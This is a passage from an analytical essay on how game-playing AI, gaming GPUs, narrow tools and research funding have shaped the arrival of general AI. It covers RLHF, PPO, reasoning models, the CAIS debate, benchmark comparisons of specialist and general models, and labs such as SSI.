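e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, for example, the chance that the person chooses A is 73%. If the person chooses B, training lowers R(A) and raises R(B). Christiano and colleagues needed human judgements on less than 1% of the program's behaviour. They could teach a new skill, such as a backflip by a simulated robot, with about an hour of a person's time.

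Applying the method to language took two years. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that he tried it on a language model in mid-2017, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. The transformer was only just appearing at the time. His colleague Geoffrey Irving built a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language project in 2019. Later work led to InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

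Christiano would probably have reached language models without Atari, because he had been writing about the approach since 2015 and considered language the most important place to study it. The main obstacle was model quality. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that learning from expensive human judgements was impractical, and the games were a cheap way to show they were wrong.

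### PPO, from Dota 2 to InstructGPT

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017 after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO addresses a common failure of reinforcement learning, in which a system changes too much in response to a few lucky results and loses abilities it already had.

For each action, let r be its new probability divided by its old one, and let A be how much better the result was than expected. PPO adjusts the network to increase the average of

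min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" keeps r between the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose an action with a probability of 10% turns out well. Raising its probability to 12% increases the formula's value, but raising it further does not, so the network has no reason to go beyond that until it has collected new experience.

OpenAI then used PPO to train a team of five players for Dota 2, a video game in which each side sees only part of the map and a match often lasts about 45 minutes. The system, OpenAI Five, played the equivalent of 45,000 years against itself over ten months. In April 2019 it beat the world champions in two straight games.

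OpenAI's Dota 2 project convinced many researchers that PPO, a fairly simple reinforcement learning method, would keep improving with more computing power. But InstructGPT hardly depended on that result. OpenAI put the Dota 2 training at about 770 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a million billion operations a second for a whole day), while the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took only 60. OpenAI could have discovered that PPO worked on text without first training a champion Dota 2 team.

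The lesson about scale became more useful later, when labs began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a simplified relative of PPO. But the Dota 2 project also took up years of some very good engineers' time and about a fifth as much computing as OpenAI needed to train GPT-3 a year later.

### What poker taught Noam Brown

As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, Noam Brown helped build poker programs. Labs competed every year, mostly by making their models larger. In 2015 the university's program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals. It lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Brown's lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026). A big blind is a compulsory bet that players use as a unit of winnings.

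Claudico worked out most of its strategy before the match and then played quickly from it. Brown noticed that the professionals stopped to think about difficult hands, so he and his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, designed their next program, Libratus, to calculate a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand during the later betting rounds. This is harder than looking ahead in chess, because a good move depends on what each player might be holding, and there are 1,326 possible pairs of cards. In 2017 Libratus beat four professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

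In the TED talk *AI won't plateau*, Brown (2025) said that 20 seconds of thought improved the program as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. The gain was similar in Go. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero's network at 3,055 without any search and 5,185 with it on the Elo scale, which is used to predict results. By those ratings, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system.

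Language models still answered without much thought. Brown, then at Meta, told Imbue in *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that researchers were spending more and more on training while the cost of running a model was "still fixed". He joined OpenAI later that year and helped develop its first reasoning model, o1. His slides describe o1 as working for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the model that won gold at the 2025 mathematics olympiad for hours. By 2026, models with suitable software around them could keep working for days or weeks.

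Brown brought the idea to language models, but not the poker algorithm. In a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said that the poker methods already fail in Stratego, a board game with 40 hidden pieces on each side, because there are too many possibilities to consider. AlphaGo's search did not transfer easily either. DeepSeek tried a similar search for R1 and gave up, partly because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game can.

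Language researchers supplied much of the method. In 2022 they found that a model did better on hard problems if it wrote out intermediate steps. They also had models answer a question many times and took the most common answer. This raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, according to Brown, but the gain levelled off before 100 answers. Reinforcement learning made longer reasoning more productive. DeepSeek had an early version of R1 try each question 16 times and rewarded the attempts that scored better than the rest. As the model's accuracy rose, its answers grew longer.

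It is unclear how long labs would have taken to build reasoning models without Brown's experience. He told Latent Space that he had expected the problem to take a long time, but that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, persuaded him it might not be so hard. The interviewers mentioned an unconfirmed report that Sutskever had begun a project on the same idea in 2021. Other researchers at OpenAI were already looking at reinforcement learning, though mainly as a way to learn more from limited data.

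But the idea was not obvious to everyone. Brown described a colleague who had seen OpenAI's early results, thought little of them and left for another lab, which changed its whole research plan when OpenAI announced o1. So a replacement might have taken longer than Sutskever's interest suggests, but probably months rather than many years.

### Gamers and their graphics cards

Ordinary video games, with no advanced AI in them, made a larger contribution through hardware. To draw a moving scene, a computer must do similar calculations for millions of points at once. Nvidia designed its GPUs for this, and in 2007 it released CUDA, software that let programmers use them for other work. Neural networks also consist mostly of many similar calculations, so they run well on GPUs.

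In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network called AlexNet in less than a week on two Nvidia gaming GPUs, which had sold for about $500 each. In a contest to identify objects in photographs, AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay, argues that running the network on GPUs mattered more than any new algorithm, because it allowed a much larger network.

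Gamers paid for most of the development of such chips. In the financial year that ended in January 2014, Nvidia's revenue was $4.1 billion, of which about $1.5 billion came from gaming and about $200 million from data centres. AI researchers were far too small a market to justify a new chip, but they could buy one that demand from gamers had already made cheap. Gamers were the kind of large, dependable buyer that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought could speed up a general-purpose technology.

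Computers without GPUs could have trained neural networks, but at a much higher price. In 2012 Google trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines, more than a university lab could afford. A year later, a group at Stanford trained one of the same size on three machines with GPUs.

Suppose that without gaming cards, researchers would have had a tenth as much computing power. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, they would have needed almost seven years to catch up. If they could also have spent more, and so quadrupled their computing power every year as labs did after 2012, they would have needed 1.7 years. The delay might have been shorter, because a company could have designed a chip for neural networks sooner. But Google started work on its TPU only after networks trained on GPUs had worked well in speech recognition.

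### General AI without the game programs

Text prediction, the core of today's general models, came almost entirely from work outside games. Around 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon was measuring how well people could predict the next letter of a text. The transformer came from translation research. Chatbots can discuss law, cookery and grief because they are trained on text people have written about those subjects.

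AlphaZero's greatest strength, its ability to learn without any human examples, has been hard to reproduce outside games. Brown told Latent Space that language models have followed AlphaGo's first two steps, learning from a large amount of human material and then improving by thinking longer. Many people expect the next step to be self-play, which leads towards a strategy that no opponent can reliably beat when two players compete and one's gain is the other's loss. Mathematics and ordinary work often have no such opponent, and Brown thinks the same kind of training there would produce very strange behaviour.

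Work on games also could not have led to reasoning models much before there were good text models to build on. Brown thought giving GPT-2 time to reason would have achieved almost nothing, and compared it to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess.

Other fields might have supplied the same methods, since games were often the most convenient place to test an idea but rarely the only one. Researchers in robotics and industrial control also used reinforcement learning, and both PPO and learning from preferences worked on simulated robots as well as on Atari games. The formula for predicting preferences is much older and comes from statistics.

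Hassabis sees a closer connection. He writes that the latest Gemini models use some techniques DeepMind developed for AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that AlphaGo's search and planning will be critical for general AI. He does not specify the techniques, and he has an obvious interest in presenting DeepMind's history as a single path. Still, AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's methods with a language model to prove theorems, and some researchers worked on both games and general models.

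The acceleration in AI progress since 2023 allows a rough estimate of how much sooner general AI arrives because of game-playing programs. Time horizons have since been doubling about one and a half times as fast as on the older trend. Suppose reasoning models caused the whole acceleration, and labs would have built them six months later without the example of poker and Go. The formula for an earlier wake-up then implies that the game programs brought general AI forward by about two months. Both assumptions are uncertain, and the first probably credits reasoning models with too much of the acceleration.

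### How forecasters read AlphaGo

Experts had misjudged game-playing programs before AlphaGo. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), McDermott admitted that only a year before Kasparov's defeat he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. When AlphaGo arrived, many people thought it had come about a decade early and concluded that AI as a whole was moving faster than expected.

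Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy, was more cautious. The day before the match with Lee, he argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that much of the apparent leap came from resources. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than other Go teams. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs. The smallest, with 48 processors and one GPU, was perhaps no better than the latest rival programs. Extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman Go within four years, only about a year too early.

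Brundage thought DeepMind had found "general approaches for building narrow systems", and that this need not mean much progress towards general systems. A general system would have to use what it learned from one task in another, and nobody had yet made a breakthrough there as striking as AlphaGo. This reading has held up very well, since the breakthrough came with large language models rather than a better game player. It also depended even more on hardware than AlphaGo had. Brundage was less sure about timing, and could not say whether people should be surprised if Google soon announced an assistant that was very good with language.

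Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson drew opposite conclusions from AlphaGo. Since 2008 they had debated whether one AI project might suddenly leap far ahead of the rest of the world, a possibility they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, because a few deep insights might be enough. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements spread over many companies. According to notes of his conversation with Open Philanthropy (2016), he saw the brain as many different modules, so improving any one of them would help only a little.

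Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, pointed out that one insight had let DeepMind jump ahead of other Go companies without buying parts from them or copying most of their detailed work. AlphaGo Zero seemed to strengthen his case. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, stressed that it had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and become stronger. He had expected fast progress, but what happened was more extreme than he had expected.

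Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool for a narrow job. Programmers have long had such tools, including methods that sort lists far faster than any person can, and his view had always allowed for them. An AI that could do most of the work in an economy would still need a great many tools, combined in complicated ways.

Later general models fit parts of both views. Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post that much the same was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple design with a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs. That counts against Hanson, who expected broad ability to require many separate parts. He had also estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long.

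But Hanson was right about other things, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives him a slightly better record overall. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter much more than computing power, and thought that AI projects would find it hard to use one another's improvements. Instead, developers settled on the transformer and could borrow improvements easily. Language models also depend heavily on what people have written, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. The essay adds that the programs for StarCraft II and Dota 2 needed human data to get started. That is true of DeepMind's StarCraft player but not of OpenAI Five, which learned by playing against itself.

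DeepMind's lead in Go did not give it a lasting lead in general AI, although Yudkowsky's reading might have suggested it would. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, less than seven years after AlphaGo beat Lee, Google had to hurry to catch up.

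## Whether good narrow tools remove the demand for general systems

Robin Hanson expected an economy run by AI to need a great many specialised tools. If companies can build those tools one at a time, customers may have so many good tools that few customers would pay for a general system. Narrow products would then delay general AI by reducing demand for it.

The argument depends on how much a general system adds to what people already have. Suppose a firm would pay up to $100 a month for software that did all its office work. Specialised tools already do $90 worth of that work for $30, so the firm gains $60. It will switch to a general system that does all the work only if the price is below $40. Better and cheaper tools therefore reduce what a developer of general AI can hope to earn.

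*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for an essay prize on the future of AI, frames its argument as a bet that 1,000 separate narrow networks would beat one general system at any real business or military objective, given equal data and computing power. It argues that the general system would need more training and more safety checks, and would answer slowly because every request would pass through an enormous network. The essay predicts that developers will prove they can build general AI and then "never bother" with it.

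One problem is that 1,000 networks cover only the 1,000 tasks somebody thought of in advance. The essay also assumes that a network with fixed parameters can't carry out a long plan, because it has no way to track which steps it has finished. Today's agents avoid this problem by keeping notes.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler's version of the argument allows for tasks that nobody foresaw. He called his proposal "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Sotala (2020) explains that a service does a particular task within fixed limits on time and resources, and that its results are limited too. Translation is a service in this sense, even if doing it superbly takes deep knowledge of history and engineering.

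In CAIS, the collection of services as a whole is general, so no single system has to be able to do everything. Some services interpret people's requests, some coordinate other services, and some develop new ones. If a customer wants something that no existing service can do, the development services work out what the customer means, build a system for the task, test it and add it to the collection.

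Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers part of the space, and the gaps are tasks that no service covers yet. Software could find the right service by turning a request into a list of numbers and looking for the service with the most similar list. Neural networks already make such comparisons internally.

Eric Drexler says the "C" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. In his view, anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do something beyond CAIS has either misunderstood the proposal or rejected it as unworkable. The agent he argues against is a single system that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals. He thinks companies and armies have surprisingly weak reasons to build one, because services could do the work they want done.

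CAIS therefore gives no reason to expect general AI to arrive later. A collection of services that did most of people's intellectual work would effectively be general AI, and Drexler expected AI to speed up its own development before then, since AI research also consists of tasks that AI can automate. The services might replace AGI agents, which are one kind of general AI, but he thought advanced services would also make such agents easier to build, and that somebody would build them "unless actively prevented".

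Drexler was less accurate about how developers would achieve breadth. He argued that specialisation has lasting advantages because subjects such as organic chemistry and financial management have little in common. He found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all of human knowledge, but large language models soon showed what it could mean.

He was right that AI systems would divide up work, though much of the division now happens inside general models. His example was a translation network in which one component sent each piece of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks, chosen from thousands. The experts had specialised during training without anyone assigning their specialties. Many general models now use this design, but their developers train all the experts together and sell them as one product.

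### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that developers will find it hard to stop at tools. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, who suggested that general AI could work like Google Maps. The program would calculate and display the best option, and a person would decide what to do.

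Branwen's first objection is economic. If a person has to approve each trade, and approval takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. As the program improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining time, and the firm gains more by removing them. Human checkers can also add mistakes. In "advanced chess", people play with a program's help, and from about 2007 many games were decided by human errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

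The second objection is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. An agent can also do everything a tool can, by taking no action, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool. Branwen adds that this requires the agent to have enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

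These arguments support autonomy, which is different from breadth. A trading program can buy and sell without approval but be unable to do anything else. One of Branwen's examples is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. Both were narrow recommenders. Drexler's services can also include agents.

Autonomy favours general systems when a job is long and varied. An agent that plans a trip by itself may have to read a visa rule, dispute a charge and write to a hotel, and a narrow agent would have to hand the job back at the first task it wasn't built for. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that labs are making their models into agents because users want agents and building them makes business sense. The rush for personal agents in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI had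 to stop selling one of its plans, supports this explanation.

### When one general model becomes cheaper

Drexler mentions critics who thought it would cost too much to develop a separate system for every kind of work. Let F be the cost of training a general model, a the cost of adapting it to one task, and d the cost of building a narrow tool for one task. Covering n tasks costs F + na with the general model and nd with narrow tools, so the general model is cheaper when

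n > F/(d − a)

Suppose the general model costs $1 billion to train (F) and $1 million to adapt to each task (a), while a narrow tool for each task costs $5 million (d). The general model becomes cheaper after 250 tasks. It probably also costs more to run, because it is larger. If the extra running cost for each task is r, the break-even point becomes F/(d − a − r) tasks.

| Change to the example | Tasks at which the general model becomes cheaper |
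|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| General model costs $4 billion to train | 1,000 |
| Narrow tools cost $2 million each | 1,000 |
| General model costs $2 million more to run for each task | 500 |
| General model costs $4 million more to run for each task | Never |

The money a narrow system saves depends on how often people use it. If a general model costs a fifth of a cent more per request, the difference reaches $4 million after 2 billion requests. A tool for drafting parish newsletters will never get that many requests, but a social network's recommender can get them within hours. General models should therefore replace narrow systems in the many tasks with few users, while narrow systems should remain in use for the small number of tasks with enormous traffic.

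Once a developer has trained a general model for other customers, a new customer pays a price that includes only a small part of F. This makes it hard to sell a new narrow tool for an uncommon task. Competition between labs has the opposite effect, because three labs that each train a similar model need three times as many tasks between them to cover their costs.

Narrow tools also get more expensive when people want to combine them, because somebody has to write the connections. Alexa's developers had this problem with its skills. Drexler answers that automation will make new services much cheaper to develop. That would raise the number of narrow tools at which a general system breaks even, but if a general model does the development, somebody must already have paid for that model.

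Even if narrow tools replaced much of the demand for general systems, they might not delay general AI for long. With research inputs growing fourfold a year, permanently losing half the money for general research would delay it by six months, and losing 90% would delay it by about 20 months. A longer delay would require the tools to slow the growth of research spending year after year.

### Contests between specialised and general systems

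Customers may still choose a specialised system that costs more if it does better work. OpenAI was able to compare specialised and general systems in programming. Its specialised system, o1-ioi, competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that OpenAI's researchers started with the general model o1, gave it more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, and designed a strategy for the contest.

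OpenAI's researchers split each problem into its separately scored parts and had o1-ioi write 10,000 programs for each part. They ran these programs on 256 test inputs and grouped those with the same outputs. They then used a formula tuned on earlier contests to choose 50 programs to submit for each problem. The system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it near the middle of the human contestants. Choosing the 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average.

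OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the special strategy. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. These scored 396 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had developed some checks of its own. It often wrote a slow but simple program and compared that program's answers with those of its faster one.

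The comparison makes general models look better than they should, because o3 had far more training than o1-ioi. Ratings from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, help to separate the effect of specialisation from that of extra training. The original o1 was rated 1673, o1-ioi 2214 and o3 2724. Specialisation thus achieved about half the gain that came with o3, the next general model. OpenAI announced o3 less than four months after the contest, so o1-ioi's lead didn't last long.

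General models also caught up quickly in mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six problems. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages for the systems, and the computation took two to three days.

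A year later, a version of Google's Gemini read the problems in ordinary language and solved five of the six within the contestants' four-and-a-half-hour time limit (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). This Gemini wasn't purely general, because Google DeepMind had trained it further in mathematical reasoning and given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. OpenAI's model also solved five, and the South China Morning Post described both as general-purpose reasoning models.

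By 2026, olympiad scores no longer distinguished specialist systems from general models. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot all scored 42 out of 42, as did a system from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

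Companies in finance and medicine have had similar experiences. In 2023 Bloomberg trained a language model, BloombergGPT, on text that was about half financial. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with general models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 did much better at answering questions about company reports, although a small model trained for the purpose was better at picking out names in financial documents.

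Google's Med-PaLM 2 was a general model with extra medical training. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got GPT-4 to score higher than Med-PaLM 2 on questions like those in American medical licensing exams, without retraining it. They showed it similar questions with worked answers, had it reason step by step, and combined its answers from several attempts. GPT-4 was probably also a stronger base model, so the comparison doesn't prove that specialised training is useless.

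| Test | Specialised system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 programming olympiad, out of 600 | o1-ioi: 213 | o3: 396 |
| Mathematics olympiads of 2024 and 2025, out of 42 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: 28 | Gemini Deep Think: 35 |
| Questions about company reports | BloombergGPT: 43% | GPT-4: 76% |
| Medical exam questions | Med-PaLM 2: 86.5% | GPT-4: 90.2% |

Recent programming results are more favorable to specialized models. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) further trained two of Nvidia's general models on worked solutions to contest problems. The larger model attempted the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics during the contest. It submitted programs in rounds and used the scores from each round to write better ones. It scored 535 points, compared with 498 for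 the best human contestant.

The result depended on up to 760 of Nvidia's latest chips running at once. Ficek and colleagues had also adapted the system for this contest, but their standard method averaged 522 points in later runs, so the adaptations made little difference. When each model had a single attempt at the 2025 problems, the specialist model behind Nvidia's contest system scored 59%, while GLM-5.2, a general model from Z.ai, scored 66%.

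Specialised training helped Nvidia's smaller model far more than its larger one. The smaller model, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, improved its score on the 2025 problems from 22% to 48.5%. The larger model, which uses 55 billion, had scored slightly less than that before its own extra training. A company that needs only one kind of work can therefore save a lot by running a small specialised model.

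Both of Nvidia's specialized systems learned from general models, though. The smaller one was trained on 1.2 million worked answers from DeepSeek's V4-Flash, and the contest system learned from GLM-5.2. If nobody had paid to develop those general models, the specialized systems would have been much harder to make.

### Where narrow systems still win

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, shows how a narrow system can stay more accurate than a general one. It calculates where each atom ends up when a protein's chain of amino acids folds. Its developers designed the network around geometry and the evolutionary history of proteins, and trained it on shapes that biologists had already measured. A chatbot has learned mostly from text and has no comparable way to calculate the positions of thousands of atoms. A general agent that needs a protein's shape does better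 to run AlphaFold than to work out the shape itself.

Recommender systems are cheaper and faster than general models. Suppose 3 billion people each open a social network ten times a day. If using a general model to choose their posts costs a fifth of a cent more each time, the company pays an extra $60 million a day, or about $22 billion a year. The model also has to choose among thousands of posts before the user gets impatient.

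Small models can do routine jobs inside a larger agent, such as putting an answer into the format that another program expects. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia estimated that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. For three agents they examined, they guessed that small models could take over between 40% and 70% of the requests sent to large ones, but they did not build the cheaper versions to check.

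AlphaFold and small models can increase the demand for general systems. An agent that can use AlphaFold is worth more to a biologist, and one that passes routine work to small models is cheaper to run. The large model's developer earns less from each job when small models do part of it, but customers may give a cheaper agent many more jobs. Recommenders are closer to substitutes for general systems, since a social network with a good one gains little by replacing it with a general model.

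### Real-world testing

Arvind Narayanan thinks developers have to learn from their products' failures in real use, which is another reason to expect specialised products to persist. In his conversation with Cotra, he added that the consequences of errors matter as well as the difficulty of collecting data. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, more useful than an agent that shops on the web, because a bad report harms the user less than a wrong purchase. A company can work through the failures in one kind of job and sell a product for it long before an agent is reliable at every kind.

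Ajeya Cotra objected that practice in one area might carry over to others. After 10 million attempts at various video games, an AI might need only 10,000 instead of 10 million examples of long real-world tasks to become a lawyer. She suspected that agents were unreliable because they lacked one or two abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. Once those reached human level, developers might not have to test each product so extensively.

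Narayanan agreed that this was the right thing to watch. He said he would be persuaded by a real-world skill that developers had created mostly in the lab, such as driving or planning a wedding. He said a personal assistant that could send emails and book flights would also be "a big shift" if it worked well enough in 2025 or 2026 for him to want it.

The personal agents that OpenAI and SpaceX sold in 2026 come close to meeting his second test, since many people paid for them. These sales support Cotra's view that a general product could arrive soon. They are weaker evidence about transfer, because OpenAI may have learned a great deal from years of people using its earlier products. Even if Narayanan is right, many of the narrow products he describes have a general model inside them, so slow testing can keep products narrow while customers' money still goes to the developers of general models.

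### Tools as a policy

Some people want governments to replace general systems with narrow tools, which the market may not do. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, proposed this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants to prevent AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. His proposal would allow AlphaFold, which is neither general nor autonomous, and self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow.

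Aguirre would limit training to 10²⁷ operations and running a system to 10²⁰ operations a second. Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents, would reach the training limit in a little over three months at 40% of its top speed. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of tool, a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own. It could have very broad knowledge, so it would replace autonomous agents but not general models.

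Satisfied consumers could help such policies by spending so little on better models that developers could no longer afford the research, or by accepting a ban because they would lose little from it.

Good narrow tools are unlikely to remove the demand for general systems among today's customers. OpenAI kept building more intelligent models even though Greg Brockman thought people with simple questions might not benefit much from them. For the demand to disappear, businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue, would have to be content with narrow tools as well as consumers. Even a content business could change its mind when a rival replaced its own human checkers with an agent. Investors would also have to stop expecting large profits from general AI. And AI companies want general models for their own research, which consumer products can't provide.

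A ban on general AI has better prospects, because it doesn't require the demand to disappear. Voters would have to believe that narrow tools could provide most of what they want from general AI, including new medicines. This was easier to argue before personal agents went on sale, since strict limits on autonomy might now take away something people already pay for. The ban would also have to cover every country with enough chips, because consumers who are satisfied with narrow tools can't stop a lab in another country from building general AI.

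Governments would also have to keep lowering the limits. If algorithms keep improving 2.8-fold a year, then after two years a developer within a fixed training limit could build a model that would have needed nearly eight times as much computation at the start.

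## Whether research would advance without the products

Some researchers would keep trying to build general AI even if no customer wanted it. People often go further and claim that research will produce more capable systems regardless of which products sell. If they are right, every AI product is highly replaceable and none can do much to change when general AI arrives. They have to assume that enough talented people want general AI for its own sake, that somebody will pay them without needing revenue, that chips will keep getting cheaper, and that algorithms will keep improving.

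### DeepMind and OpenAI before they had customers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI, and investors backed them before they had a product. Google bought the lab in 2014 for a reported £400 million and then spent far more on it. DeepMind's British accounts show losses of about £1.25 billion from 2017 to 2019, and its revenue came mostly from other companies owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2019 Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. By the end of 2020 the lab had produced AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold.

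DeepMind did first-rate research for a decade with almost no outside customers. That is poor evidence that products don't matter, because Alphabet funded the research by selling adverts, which narrow AI systems match to viewers.

OpenAI published PPO, helped develop RLHF and built the first two GPT models before it had investors or anything to sell. It started as a non-profit in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, but received about $130 million in donations. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its budget, while DeepMind's costs were about $440 million.

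OpenAI's leaders concluded in early 2017 that general AI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected to raise as a non-profit, according to their 2024 account of their dispute with Elon Musk. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and the first commercial product, paid access to GPT-3, followed in June 2020. Musk was suing them when they published the account, so they had a reason to present the move to profit-making as unavoidable. But OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 alone, nearly 40 times the total its donors had given.

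### Safe Superintelligence and its backers

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI planned to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across most intellectual work, without selling anything first. At launch, the company promised to avoid the distraction of revenue targets and commercial releases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

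Investors accepted these terms. SSI had raised $1 billion by September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported the following February that SSI, still without revenue, was raising more at a valuation of over $30 billion. SSI raised $2 billion in that round, and The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that even the investors had seen little of the research.

In July 2026 Nvidia made what SSI called a "substantial" investment in the company. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI said the money would let it multiply its compute tenfold within a year, and that "we reached the point where our research is worth scaling". Neither company disclosed the amount. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh) cites The Economist's figures of $5 billion for Nvidia's investment and $8 billion for SSI's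 total funding, while SiliconANGLE puts the total at just over $7 billion. Nvidia said it had examined SSI's secret research and found real progress, but it also makes the chips SSI will use, so its judgement is not entirely impartial.

SSI still had not released a notable model or paper when Nvidia invested. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, and that one of them, Gavin Baker, expected a first model within days. The model was rumoured to change its own parameters as it read, which would be a step towards continuous learning, something today's models lack. Singh's October survey of new labs mentions no SSI release and still quotes the company's aim of "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

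Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that SSI's research budget was closer to its rivals' than it looked, because they spend so much on serving customers and developing products. He has a point, but the gap is still large. At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends $8 billion on training and research in about eight months. Sutskever also said SSI might release something before superintelligence after all, partly because people need to see powerful AI in use to understand it.

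SSI is one of many young research companies that journalists call neolabs. According to The Economist, 29 of them raised $23 billion over two years, and fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. One of the newest is Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean founded in August 2026 to automate the cycle of proposing, running and learning from experiments. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.2 billion in its first round and had 43 staff and no launch date.

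Investors are willing to fund research years before it earns anything, but they expect it to earn a great deal eventually, and much of the money they invest comes from products. Nvidia gets its money from selling chips to companies that serve AI customers, and Alphabet, which backed both SSI and Discovery Loop, gets most of its revenue from adverts. Venture capitalists have also watched OpenAI and Anthropic become enormous businesses. They probably would not have given SSI $1 billion within four months if ChatGPT had never existed.

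The Chinese lab DeepSeek depended less on the AI boom. It grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and was funded from its profits. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was pursuing general AI rather than quick sales. But the fund had made its money partly with trading programs, which are narrow systems.

Governments can fund research that has no customers, but they lose patience too. In the 1980s the Reagan administration put $1 billion into the Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping for military uses of AI and fearing Japanese competition. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, says the programme is now universally regarded as a failure.

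### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

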